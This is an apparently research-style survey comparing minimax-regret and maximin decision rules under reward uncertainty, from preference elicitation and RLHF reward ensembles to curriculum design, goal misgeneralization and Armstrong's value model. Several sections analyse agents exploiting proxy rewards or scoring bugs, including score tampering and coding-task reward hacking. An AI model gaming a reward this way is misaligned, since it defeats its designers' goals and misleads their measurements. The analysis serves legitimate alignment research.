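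Regan and Boutilier also measured true regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the true reward. They report that minimax-regret policies beat maximin policies "by a wide margin", but show the size of the difference only in graphs. Better questions don't fully explain the difference, because the widest-range method asks the same questions whichever rule picks the policy. Except in the earliest rounds, minimax regret with weighted questions even beat both maximin procedures on guaranteed value, the measure that maximin optimizes.

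A more realistic test had two computer servers sharing three units of capacity under changing demand, a problem with 90 states and 10 actions. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The regret-based planner asked questions about 12 percent of the 900 rewards, while the maximin planner asked questions about 68 percent.

### Why the tests favored regret

Maximin plans with the lower limit of each range, which is the midpoint minus half the range's width, so it in effect penalizes uncertainty. If all the ranges have the same width, this penalty lowers every policy's value equally, and maximin chooses the policy that is best at the midpoints. When there are only two policies to choose from, minimax regret applies no such penalty and picks the one that is worth more at the midpoints.

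The penalty helps when the uncertain rewards tend to be bad. For the random problems in their 2010 paper, Regan and Boutilier drew the width of each reward range at random and placed the range uniformly at random around the true reward. Rewards with wide ranges were therefore no more likely to be bad than good, so the penalty only steered the maximin planner away from useful actions. The same seems true of the 2009 problems, which had independent random limits.

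An exploit would break this pattern. A designer can set tight limits on the reward for familiar actions, but may leave the upper limit at the top of the scale for a state that nobody has visited. If the agent tampers with its own score in that state, the range is wide and the true reward is near the bottom. The midpoint is then far too high, and the penalty that lowered the maximin planner's value in the random problems would protect that planner from the exploit.

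The experiments show that minimax regret does better than maximin when the uncertainty is unbiased, but they don't test whether a mistaken high-upside hypothesis would mislead it. The true reward was always in the hypothesis set and every answer was correct, so realizability held throughout and no proxy failed.

### Asking about the upside

The weighted questions are also the best defense of regret against false upsides. They take account of where the adversary's policy goes, so when the planner's regret comes from possibly missing a high reward, it asks the user about that reward. In the example with one untested action, if that action's reward is really −1, the user answers "no" each time and the planner updates its policy after each answer.

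| "No" answers | Upper limit | Share of time on the untested action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 49 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 2.125 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.5625 | 0 |

After six answers from the user, the high-value hypothesis no longer leads the agent to take the harmful action, but after five the agent still spends over a third of its time on it. The user must also answer before the agent acts and must recognize the action as harmful. If the answers come from the faulty proxy, they instead support the hypothesis that the action is highly rewarding.

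Practical planners can't list every policy the adversary might reply with, so they approximate with a subset. A subset that left out the exploit would understate its effect on regret. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier build the subset by repeatedly adding the policy that, for some reward function, improves most on those already in it. After 500 policies, the largest error had fallen below 1 percent of its starting value. This method would also add a policy with an exceptional upside among the first.

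A different objection is that a regret bound for one set of policies generally doesn't carry over to another, as *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out. The paper also notes that elicitation by minimax regret bounds the regret once the questions are answered, but not the number of questions needed to reach a given bound. It instead estimates how much each person cares about each consideration, because those weights stay useful when the available policies change. This matters for an agent that keeps discovering new options, because regret can be low now even if the user has said nothing about an exploit the agent finds later.

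### Candidate rewards from demonstrations

An agent can also learn about rewards through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that scores demonstrated behavior highly. Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, and an agent that optimizes the wrong one may get high reward without doing the task. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train for minimax regret over a set of candidates.

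The set contains every reward function under which the demonstrations perform within a fixed margin of the best policy. Training alternates between three steps. An "antagonist" policy learns to do as well as it can under the current reward function, as a stand-in for the best policy. The "protagonist", the policy the designer will use, learns to narrow the gap between its performance and the antagonist's. A search then changes the reward function, within the set, to widen that gap. Zhou and Li adapted the two policies from earlier work that varies the agent's environment instead of its reward.

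The allowance also caps the upside, although Zhou and Li don't describe it in these terms. No candidate can value any policy above the demonstrations by more than the allowance. In the earlier example, the agent can choose cautious A, proxy-leaning B or exploit E. If the proxy is right, E is worth 20 and A is worth 16 less. If the demonstrations show A, an allowance of 5 excludes the proxy hypothesis, and the agent chooses A. An allowance of 20 keeps the hypothesis, and the minimax-regret choice is still B. With the smaller allowance, the agent keeps choosing A however high the exploit's score goes, because a higher score makes the proxy hypothesis fit the demonstrations worse, whereas plain minimax regret never counts a high score against the proxy.

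Zhou and Li call a reward function task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. They prove that, under certain conditions, minimax regret produces an acceptable policy. Suppose that, under each aligned candidate, any policy within some margin of the best is acceptable, and that one policy has regret below that margin under every candidate. The minimax-regret policy's largest regret can't be higher than that policy's, so it is also within the margin and therefore acceptable.

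The proof requires at least one aligned reward function in the set and a policy with low regret under the misaligned candidates. A candidate that gives an exploit an enormous value would violate the second condition, because every acceptable policy would have a large regret under it. So the theorem does not cover the case in which a high-value hypothesis does the most damage. Zhou and Li argue that the expert's policy plausibly has low regret under every reward function in the set. That is reasonable with a small allowance, but too small an allowance can exclude the aligned reward functions. They suggest starting with a small allowance and adjusting it based on the results, which requires someone who can tell whether the agent has really done the task.

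In the experiments, agents learned to cross small mazes from either ten demonstrations or one. They saw only a small area in front of them, and objects moved between episodes. Adding minimax regret to two standard imitation methods produced good policies with less practice, especially with a single demonstration. The regret-trained agents also did better in mazes that differed from the demonstrated one. On simulated robots learning from fixed data, average scores over four runs rose from 106.9 to 111.2, from 80.8 to 92.9 and from 113.3 to 121 for three robots, and stayed at 108.4 for a fourth. The second robot's 12-point gain is within the baseline's standard deviation of 17.6, so it may be partly due to chance.

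These results support training on a set of reward functions instead of a single learned one. They don't show that minimax regret works better than maximin over the same set, because the baselines were ordinary imitation methods. The tasks also didn't include a planted loophole with a high proxy score.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face reward uncertainty on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score well on the reward model. The score is a proxy for answer quality, and if training continues long enough, it often keeps rising while the answers get worse.

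One remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models for the same task. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two common methods, which train the language model on either the ensemble's lowest score or its average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. Both are pessimistic about value and don't involve regret. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also takes the lowest reward, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) presents the earlier ensemble methods as forms of pessimism. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) comes closer to regret, but it compares the policy with a fixed reference policy, which makes it a form of baseline regret.

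A limited search found no study up to October 2026 that minimizes worst-case regret over an ensemble of reward models. A simple example suggests that doing so could favor exploits. Suppose five reward models all give a cautious answer 5 points. Four of them give an exploit 2 points, and the fifth gives it 30. The cautious answer has the higher worst-case score, 5 against 2. But its largest regret is 25, while the exploit's is 3, so minimax regret selects the exploit. If randomization is allowed, minimax regret still selects the exploit with probability $25/28$, or about 0.89. Adding models to the ensemble makes an outlier like the fifth more likely.

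### Regret around a single reward model

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret to language-model training with a single reward model. Their hypotheses are all the reward functions close to that model, meaning that for each prompt, the true scores of the possible answers may differ from the model's scores by a total of at most $\delta$.

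Given this set, the adversary's best reply is to add all of $\delta$ to a single answer that has a high proxy score but that the language model rarely gives. In practice, the correction is therefore a bonus for such answers rather than the penalty one might expect. The optimal policy puts most of its probability on the top-scoring answer and the rest on close competitors. As $\delta$ grows, it approaches equal probabilities for all answers.

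The maximin rule over the same set instead spreads probability evenly over some number of top answers. The table shows both of Wang and colleagues' solutions for three invented answers with proxy scores of 10, 8 and 4.

| $\delta$ | Rule | Exploit (10) | Moderate (8) | Cautious (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Minimax regret | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 6 | Maximin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 14 | Minimax regret | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
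| 14 | Maximin | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Wang and colleagues prove that minimax regret achieves at least as much true value as maximin if the proxy ranks the answers correctly. This is because the regret policy never gives the top-ranked answers, taken together, less probability than the maximin policy does. If the proxy ranks the answers in reverse, the same property can make minimax regret do worse. For example, with true values of −10, 3 and 9 and $\delta = 14$, the regret policy is worth −3.2 on average and the maximin policy 0.7.

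If an exploit's proxy score is at least $\delta$ above that of the next-best option, both rules choose the exploit with certainty. Every hypothesis lies near the proxy, so none assigns the exploit a reward low enough for either rule to avoid it.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on a language model with half a billion parameters, averaging over five training runs per method. They used a separate, larger reward model to measure true quality, and the proxy agreed with it on 85.7 percent of answer pairs. The table gives the largest improvement in the larger reward model's score during training and the improvement in the proxy score at that point.

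| Method | Best quality gain | Proxy gain at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, bonus spread over answers, growing $\delta$ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| Standard training (GRPO) | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Standard training (PPO) | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Minimax regret, bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Maximin near the proxy | 0.79 | 2.55 |

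The best version let $\delta$ grow as the language model moved away from its starting point, on the theory that the proxy becomes less reliable there. The growing $\delta$ matters because the simpler version, with a bonus for one answer, did worse than standard training. Maximin used a fixed $\delta$, so the choice of rule doesn't fully explain the gap between 0.79 and 1.43. Wang and colleagues also used the larger reward model to label the proxy's training data and tune their settings, so the proxy tracked "true" quality more closely than a developer could count on.

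When the proxy agreed with the larger model on 95.2 percent of pairs, the methods performed about equally well. At 73.6 percent, over-optimization was more severe, and Wang and colleagues report that regret could help more. The proxy ranked most pairs correctly at all three levels, which is close to the assumption of their theorem. But average agreement is a poor measure of how often training finds an exploit.

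## Training agents on the situations where they fall furthest short

Researchers also use regret to decide what an agent should practise, and this has produced the strongest evidence that regret protects against proxies. Unlike the planner with an uncertain reward function, the designer is sure of the reward function but doesn't know which situations the agent will meet. Researchers call each possible situation a level. In a maze, a level specifies the positions of the walls, start and goal. Each level is a hypothesis about the world, and the agent has a regret on each one.

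### Levels built to maximize regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an adversary, a second learning system, should generate the training levels. An adversary that minimizes the agent's reward trains the agent to follow maximin. In a maze, the easiest way to minimize reward is to wall off the goal, but the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze. An adversary that maximizes regret avoids this problem, because the best attainable reward in an unsolvable maze is also zero, so the regret is zero.

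Nobody knows the best attainable reward in a newly built maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with another agent:

1. The adversary places a starting point, a goal and up to 50 walls on a grid.
2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist that Zhou and Li later adapted, each try the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
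4. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for a larger gap, and the protagonist for a smaller one.

Agents earn more for reaching the goal quickly, so the gap between the antagonist's reward and the protagonist's is largest on the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary must build harder mazes. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly do the best they can, the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy, but they can't guarantee that training reaches such an equilibrium.

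The agents were tested on mazes designed by a person. On one called Labyrinth, regret-trained agents reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against the reward-minimizing adversary and 0 percent for agents trained on random mazes. On a harder maze, regret-trained agents reached the goal in 18 percent of trials and the other two groups never did.

### A theorem with a limit on the upside

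Dennis and colleagues also argue that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret will find such a policy. Their theorem assumes that every reward counts clearly as a success or a failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either group.

If the gap between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure is larger than the variation in rewards within either outcome, a policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret smaller than the gap on every level. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap, so minimax regret can't select it when a policy that succeeds on every solvable level exists.

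Maximin can choose a policy that never succeeds, even when another policy succeeds on some levels. In one counterexample, scores from 75 to 100 are successes and scores from −1 to 0 are failures. Policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects A because its lowest score is 0 and B's is −1. Minimax regret selects B because its largest regret is 1 and A's is 100.

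The theorem's condition on the spread of successes prevents a high reward on one level from determining which policy is chosen. Suppose a reliable policy earns 75 on each of two levels, and a gamble earns X on the first and 0 on the second. The largest regret is X − 75 for the reliable policy and 75 for the gamble, so minimax regret picks the gamble once X passes 150. The theorem's condition fails at the same point, because the successes then span more than the 75 that separates them from failure. If one level can offer a large enough reward, the theorem no longer guarantees an agent that succeeds on every level.

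It also covers only agents that commit to a single policy. In another of their examples, one policy earns 75 on all five levels, and each of five others earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, with each failing on a different level. Among single policies, the reliable one has the smallest maximum regret, 25. But an agent that picks one of the other five at random averages 80 on every level, which lowers its maximum regret to 20, although it scores 0 a fifth of the time.

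### The mouse that learns to go to the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this kind of training stops an agent from learning a proxy goal. In the main example, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that learns "go to the corner" does almost as well in training as one that learns "go to the cheese". When the cheese is elsewhere, the first mouse still runs skilfully to the corner but gets no reward. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

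The corner is a different kind of proxy from the call centre's count of finished calls. The call-centre manager measures the wrong thing, whereas the mouse learns to treat the corner as a stand-in even though its trainer measures the right thing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal in that level. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is usually distinguishing. The table gives a simplified version in which the cheese is in the corner in 98 percent of mazes, elsewhere in 1 percent, and behind walls in 1 percent.

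| What the mouse learns | Reward, cheese in corner | Reward, cheese elsewhere | Reward, cheese walled off | Average | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The averages differ by 0.01, the lowest values are equal, and the largest regrets are as far apart as possible. An adversary that maximizes regret would therefore keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse follows it.

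### Two theorems about approximate training

Training never finds exactly the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what can go wrong when it gets close. Let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall in reward that training tolerates, with total rewards between 0 and 1. Their first theorem covers training for the highest average reward. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most $\varepsilon$, some policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly is within the tolerance. With 1 percent distinguishing levels and a tolerance of 0.01, the trainer could accept a mouse that always runs to the corner. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely training is to find such a policy.

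By the second theorem, a policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible earns a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of levels. The agent sees the whole level, so one policy could act optimally on every level, and the smallest possible maximum regret is therefore zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, however rare the level was in training.

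In the treatment and pricing problems, by contrast, the decision-maker had to act without knowing which hypothesis was true, and so accepted a worse result under one to get a better result under another. An agent that can see the level doesn't face this tradeoff, because it can take a large reward in levels that have one and behave differently in the others.

### Results in three environments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid worlds:

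- **Cheese in the corner** is the example above.
- **Cheese on a dish** has both objects in the maze. In most training levels the cheese is on the dish, so the mouse could learn to seek the dish instead.
- **Keys and chests** rewards the mouse for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has come to value keys for themselves wastes time on them.

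The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture from 0.001 percent to 10 percent and tested every agent only on distinguishing levels. The standard method trained the agent on levels drawn at random from the mixture. The regret-based methods drew from the same mixture but stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained on those. A more flexible version, ACCEL, also made small edits to the stored levels.

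Agents trained on random levels pursued the proxy in the corner and keys environments unless about 10 percent or more of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. In the corner environment, every regret-based method produced agents that went to the cheese when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower percentages. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret was highly robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

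Too little training doesn't fully explain why the agents trained on random levels did worse. In the dish environment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained them for 1.5 billion steps, and at the lowest shares they still generalized worse than most regret-trained agents did after 200 million.

The remaining failures come mostly from the adversary, which can't store a distinguishing level it never encounters. With each method, the agent therefore goes back to the proxy when the share of distinguishing levels is too low. When there were none to begin with, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese to a random place. Tests of a few trained mice on many cheese positions also found blind spots, where a mouse did badly despite doing well at nearby positions.

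Training on a wrong estimate of regret can be worse than random training. In most of these experiments, a real designer would not know the exact best reward, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also estimated it as the highest reward the agent had ever earned on the level. In the keys environment, an agent rarely does well by chance on a level with 3 chests, so the estimate was too low on the levels that mattered. ACCEL did worse with this estimate than random training did.

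### Maximin in the same mazes

In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the regret estimate with the negative of the agent's reward, which makes the adversary a maximin one. The agents did badly on both distinguishing and ordinary levels. In the corner environment, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the stored levels, compared with about 18 percent of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner.

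The theory predicts this, because if the best attainable reward on some level is zero and no reward is negative, every policy has a lowest value of zero and all policies tie. The corner-seeking mouse is then as good a maximin choice as the cheese-seeking one. The disaster hypothesis in the call centre example exposed the same weakness in maximin.

This result counts against maximin when some levels are unsolvable, but it's weaker evidence about how maximin handles exploits, because the mouse gets no penalty here for missing the cheese. If running to the corner sometimes earned −10, maximin would rule it out even with unsolvable mazes in the set. If the designer removed the unsolvable mazes, a maximin mouse would have to reach the cheese in every maze to match the best reward possible on the hardest one. The appendix didn't test either change.

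### The reward must be right in rare levels

All the results in favor of regret assume that when the adversary finds a distinguishing level, the reward signal there favors the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption, note that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases, and suggest that later work treat the true goal as uncertain there.

The following example, in which the assumption fails, is an inference from their theorem. Suppose that in one maze in 1,000, a scoring bug gives a reward of 10 for pressing against a certain wall, while cheese gives 1 everywhere. Exploiting the bug adds 9 in that maze, or 0.009 on average, so training for the average reward with a tolerance of 0.01 could accept a mouse that never learns to exploit the bug, just as it could accept a corner-seeking mouse.

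Minimax regret removes that slack. The second theorem holds for any reward function the trainer uses, even a faulty one. A mouse that goes for the cheese has a measured regret of 9 in the buggy maze and none in the others. To bring its maximum regret down to 0.01, it must press the wall about 99.9 percent of the time in the buggy maze. The adversary would store that maze as the one with the most regret and train the mouse on it until the mouse learned the exploit.

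If the mouse can recognize buggy mazes, the damage is limited to those mazes. If it can't, and pressing the wall in an ordinary maze earns nothing, the formula for splitting patients between two treatments also applies. The cheese corresponds to the known treatment and is worth 1, and the wall is worth between 0 and 10, so the minimax-regret mouse presses the wall with probability 9/10 in every maze, however rare the bug is. If every maze is solvable, maximin picks the cheese, because the cheese's lowest value is 1 and the wall's is 0.

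The adversary can target a bug only if the regret estimate reflects it. An estimate based on the highest reward ever earned would reflect the bug after a single accident, because a mouse that bumps into the wall once sets the record at 10. An antagonist that found the exploit would have the same effect. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* describes this general kind of feedback.

The agent learns from the levels in use, as *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains, and its behaviour determines the information used to choose the next levels. The exact calculation in the mouse experiments measures the shortest route to the cheese, so the bug would not affect it. But this calculation requires a designer who can already compute the true goal.

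The adversary's stored levels could also help the designer. The buggy maze would rank near the top by regret, so a person reviewing the highest-regret levels might notice that something was wrong, much as Regan and Boutilier's weighted questions can expose a false upside. This works only if someone reviews the levels before the agent has trained on the maze.

### Searching for a test

No experiment found up to October 2026 puts a mistaken reward in rare levels and then uses regret to train an agent on them. The closest proposal is in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which treats the correlation between the proxy and the true reward as unknown. It suggests, as future work, minimizing worst-case regret over the possible values of that correlation, and cites the mouse experiments as a reason for optimism.

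*SimHack* (2026) gives indirect evidence that the choice of training tasks matters when the reward is faulty. It studies reward hacking on coding tasks, where a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The researchers used a simulator to choose four orderings of the training prompts that should delay hacking, then trained real models on these and on four standard orderings. Hacking began later with the chosen orderings, and before it began, the models' rate of correct code without hacking was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. None of the orderings used regret, so the experiment doesn't show whether a regret-based ordering would delay or hasten hacking.

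This question matters in practice because researchers have applied regret-based training to language models. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024), a creator model picks prompts on which a solver model has high estimated regret and writes variations on them. If the reward comes from a learned reward model, we can again infer that a prompt for which the reward model overrates a bad answer would appear to have high regret, and that the creator would then produce more prompts like it.

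One defense is to check every answer against something other than a learned score. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies a proposer that writes short programs and a solver that predicts their output. Training rewards the proposer for difficulty, but the reward's reference answer comes from running each program, so it is correct even on strange tasks. But few of the things people want from an AI system can be checked this way.

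### Regret that no training can remove

The adversary can also keep choosing a level forever when the level's rewards are correct. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) use a T-shaped maze with the goal in the left or right arm. The agent can't see which arm has the goal, and earns 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret is 1 whatever the agent in the maze learns. They call this irreducible regret.

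Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9. The agent's regret on these mazes is never above 0.9, compared with 1 on the T-mazes, so the adversary settles on the T-mazes and the agent gets no further practice on mazes it could learn to solve. An agent that fails at ordinary mazes still satisfies minimax regret, because its largest regret is 1 whether or not it can solve them.

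In one lever game, the agent pulls one of 64 levers, of which one is correct. A correct pull earns 1 and a wrong one −1, but when the agent can't see the answer, both rewards are multiplied by 10. Guessing then has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret on a level with a visible answer can't exceed 2. The regret-trained agent spent almost all its training on hidden answers, where no agent can do better than being correct about one time in 64. It then failed when the answer was visible. The high reward kept the easy levels out of training only because the agent couldn't learn to earn it. If it could have, its regret would have fallen and the adversary that picks the levels would have chosen others.

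The results were similar on four simulated robots. The adversary could choose between walking tasks and tasks that required a specific action the robot couldn't observe, with a large reward or penalty. Regret-trained agents scored between −50 and 126 at ordinary walking, about as badly as agents trained against a reward-minimizing adversary, which scored between −49 and 148.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, scored 193 to 344. It first trains the agent on the highest-regret levels. It then sets those aside, along with any levels the agent can't tell apart from them, and repeats this on the rest. At each stage, the agent's behaviour stays fixed in the situations already covered. Beukman and colleagues prove that this keeps the original limit on regret and never raises the worst regret on the remaining levels. The method requires knowing which situations could have come from earlier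 levels. They could compute this exactly in their small environments, but a designer often couldn't.

ReMiDi wouldn't fix a mistaken reward. A buggy maze would be among the first levels, so the agent would learn the exploit at the start and keep it through every later stage, while also learning the ordinary mazes.

Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to have irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it had rarely been a serious problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could often do well on every level. Another is that regret estimates were too inaccurate to keep the adversary on the levels with the highest true regret.

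### How well the estimates track regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common versions of these estimates in *No Regrets*, using 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. The estimates weakly tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so much of the training went to levels it had already mastered. Choosing levels by true regret worked well where they could compute it. They suspect that the agent's predictions of reward, which the estimates depend on, were bad because it could see so little of its surroundings.

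Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with what they call learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, the level's score is $p(1-p)$, which is zero for levels the agent always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, for levels it solves half the time. Learnability beat the regret-based methods in all four of their test domains. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability, on the grounds that exact regret is intractable in complex environments.

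Learnability doesn't depend on the size of the reward, so a level with a reward of 10 gets no more training than one with a reward of 1. Choosing levels by learnability would drop the hidden levers, which score only about 0.015. But a guess in the T-maze succeeds half the time, so the T-maze would get the highest possible score and keep it. A level would also score well if it had a scoring bug that the agent triggered in some attempts and that counted as success. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their experiments, nobody had studied whether learnability prevents goal misgeneralization.

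Other researchers are trying to improve the regret estimates instead. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially in large environments. Their new estimate, combined with a level generator that gets feedback more often, consistently outperformed existing methods. These improvements should help regret-based training find the rare mazes that teach a mouse to follow the cheese. If the estimate tracks the measured reward more closely, training should also get better at finding the rare mazes where that reward is wrong.

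## Armstrong's example of uncertain human values

The designers of the mouse experiments knew the goal was cheese, but someone who wants an AI system to serve human values may be able to list the things people might care about without knowing which of them matter, or how. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, modeled this situation in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He compared maximin with a Bayesian mixture, which averages the hypotheses weighted by their probabilities. He doesn't discuss regret, so the regret calculations below are additions to his model.

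### Three lists of variables

Armstrong sorts the variables that might matter into three lists:

- **Valuable** variables add value in proportion to their size.
- **Necessary** variables cancel all the value from the first list if they fall to zero or below. His example is the existence of conscious minds.
- **Disastrous** variables do damage that grows exponentially as they go negative. His example is suffering.

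The agent knows how many variables on each list really belong there, but not which ones. Each hypothesis $\sigma$ is one way of picking them, and the value of an outcome under it is

$$U_\sigma = \Big(\sum_{v\in\sigma_1} v\Big)\prod_{v\in\sigma_2} H(v) \;-\; \sum_{v\in\sigma_3} e^{-v},$$

where $H(v)$ is 1 if $v$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The mixture is the average of all the $U_\sigma$. If 10 of the 100 variables on the necessary list are truly necessary, letting one of the 100 fall to zero costs a tenth of the linear value on average. If one of 10 variables on the disastrous list matters, driving one of them to −5 costs $e^5/10$, about 15.

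### The case against the minimum

Suppose only one of two variables is valuable, the agent doesn't know which, and it can set them to 10 and 0 or to 4 and 4. The mixture assigns these outcomes values of 5 and 4, so it favors the first. Maximin picks the second because its worst case is 4 rather than 0. Armstrong prefers the mixture here because he defines the first list as things people would willingly trade off against each other. He puts anything they couldn't bear to lose on another list.

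Armstrong imagines that only one in a trillion trillion of the possibly necessary variables really is necessary. A maximin agent still refuses to let any of them fall, whatever it could gain. The waste is worse if one has already fallen. Suppose the agent has 1,000 units of linear value and one possibly necessary variable is stuck below zero, so the lowest value over the hypotheses is 0. A maximin agent would destroy 999 of the units for a one-in-a-million chance of repairing the variable, because this raises the lowest value to 0.000001.

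An agent that minimizes maximum regret does nothing here, because attempting the repair has a regret of 999 if the variable isn't necessary, while doing nothing has a regret of at most 0.000001. Like Savage's ladder, Armstrong's strongest example against maximin is therefore not an objection to minimax regret.

Armstrong argues more generally that a designer who prefers the minimum must have some reason, such as a particular loss that the mixture would allow. The designer could instead estimate how bad that loss is and add it to the mixture, so that it counts against other gains. Armstrong says he hasn't fully proved this, and he allows that the minimum might be safer in practice if people are too clever when they try to write down all their tradeoffs.

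One reader objected, giving the example of a vehicle that must cross ground where an opponent has hidden a limited number of landmines. If nobody can predict the opponent, the driver should plan for the worst placement, which looks more like taking a minimum than an average.

The two approaches agree if the driver can randomize. In Armstrong's terms, suppose the agent can earn $G$ instead of 10 by sacrificing any one of $N$ variables, exactly one of which is necessary. If it picks the variable at random, it gets $G(1-1/N)$ on average whichever one is necessary. An agent using either maximin or minimax regret then accepts the gamble at the same $G$ as a Bayesian who considers all the variables equally likely to be necessary. Without randomization, the agent refuses under either rule, however large $G$ is. The two rules agree here because $G$ is attainable under every hypothesis.

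### One doubtful variable

The rules lead to different choices when it is uncertain whether a single variable is necessary. Suppose the agent has 10 units of linear value and can raise this to $G$ by letting the variable fall to zero. If the variable was necessary, the agent ends up with 0. Keeping the variable above zero yields 10 whether or not it is necessary.

A maximin agent keeps the variable for every $G$. Keeping it has a regret of $G-10$ if the variable does not matter, and sacrificing it has a regret of 10 if it matters, so a minimax-regret agent sacrifices it once $G$ exceeds 20. A Bayesian agent who assigns probability $q$ to the variable being necessary sacrifices it when $(1-q)G$ exceeds 10.

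At $q = 1/2$ the Bayesian's threshold is also 20, because with two options and two hypotheses, minimax regret makes the same choice as a Bayesian who considers the hypotheses equally likely. If the variable is more likely than not to be necessary, minimax regret accepts riskier bets than the Bayesian does. At $q = 0.9$ and $G = 21$, for example, it gives up a certain 10 for an average of about 2. If the variable probably isn't necessary, minimax regret rejects some good bets that the Bayesian would take, because it still requires $G$ to reach 20.

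Now put the variable on the disastrous list and let the agent earn $G$ by driving it down to −5. The damage if the variable matters is $e^5$, about 148. (The agent would otherwise keep the variable high enough for the penalty to be negligible.) Sacrificing it then has a regret of $e^5 + 10 - G$, and the threshold is

$$G = 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}e^5 \approx 84.$$

If the agent must drive the variable to −10, the threshold is about 11,023. The Bayesian threshold is $10 + qe^5$ or $10 + qe^{10}$, and the maximin threshold is the same with $q = 1$.

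| The doubtful variable | Minimax regret | Maximin | Bayesian, $q$ = 0.01 | Bayesian, $q$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May be necessary, falls to 0 | 20 | Never | 10.1 | 100 |
| May be disastrous, falls to −5 | 84 | 158 | 11.5 | 144 |
| May be disastrous, falls to −10 | 11,023 | 22,036 | 230 | 19,834 |

Armstrong warns that putting a variable on the wrong list brings back the Goodhart problem, and the regret column shows the same problem. If the designer lists a disastrous variable as merely necessary, the agent sacrifices it to get a $G$ of 21 and may do damage of 22,026.

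### Choosing how far to go

The table fixes how far the variable falls, but an agent would normally choose this itself. Suppose the agent earns 100 for each unit it lowers the variable, down to some minimum. If the variable doesn't matter, the best plan is to lower it to the minimum, so a lower minimum lets the agent earn more.

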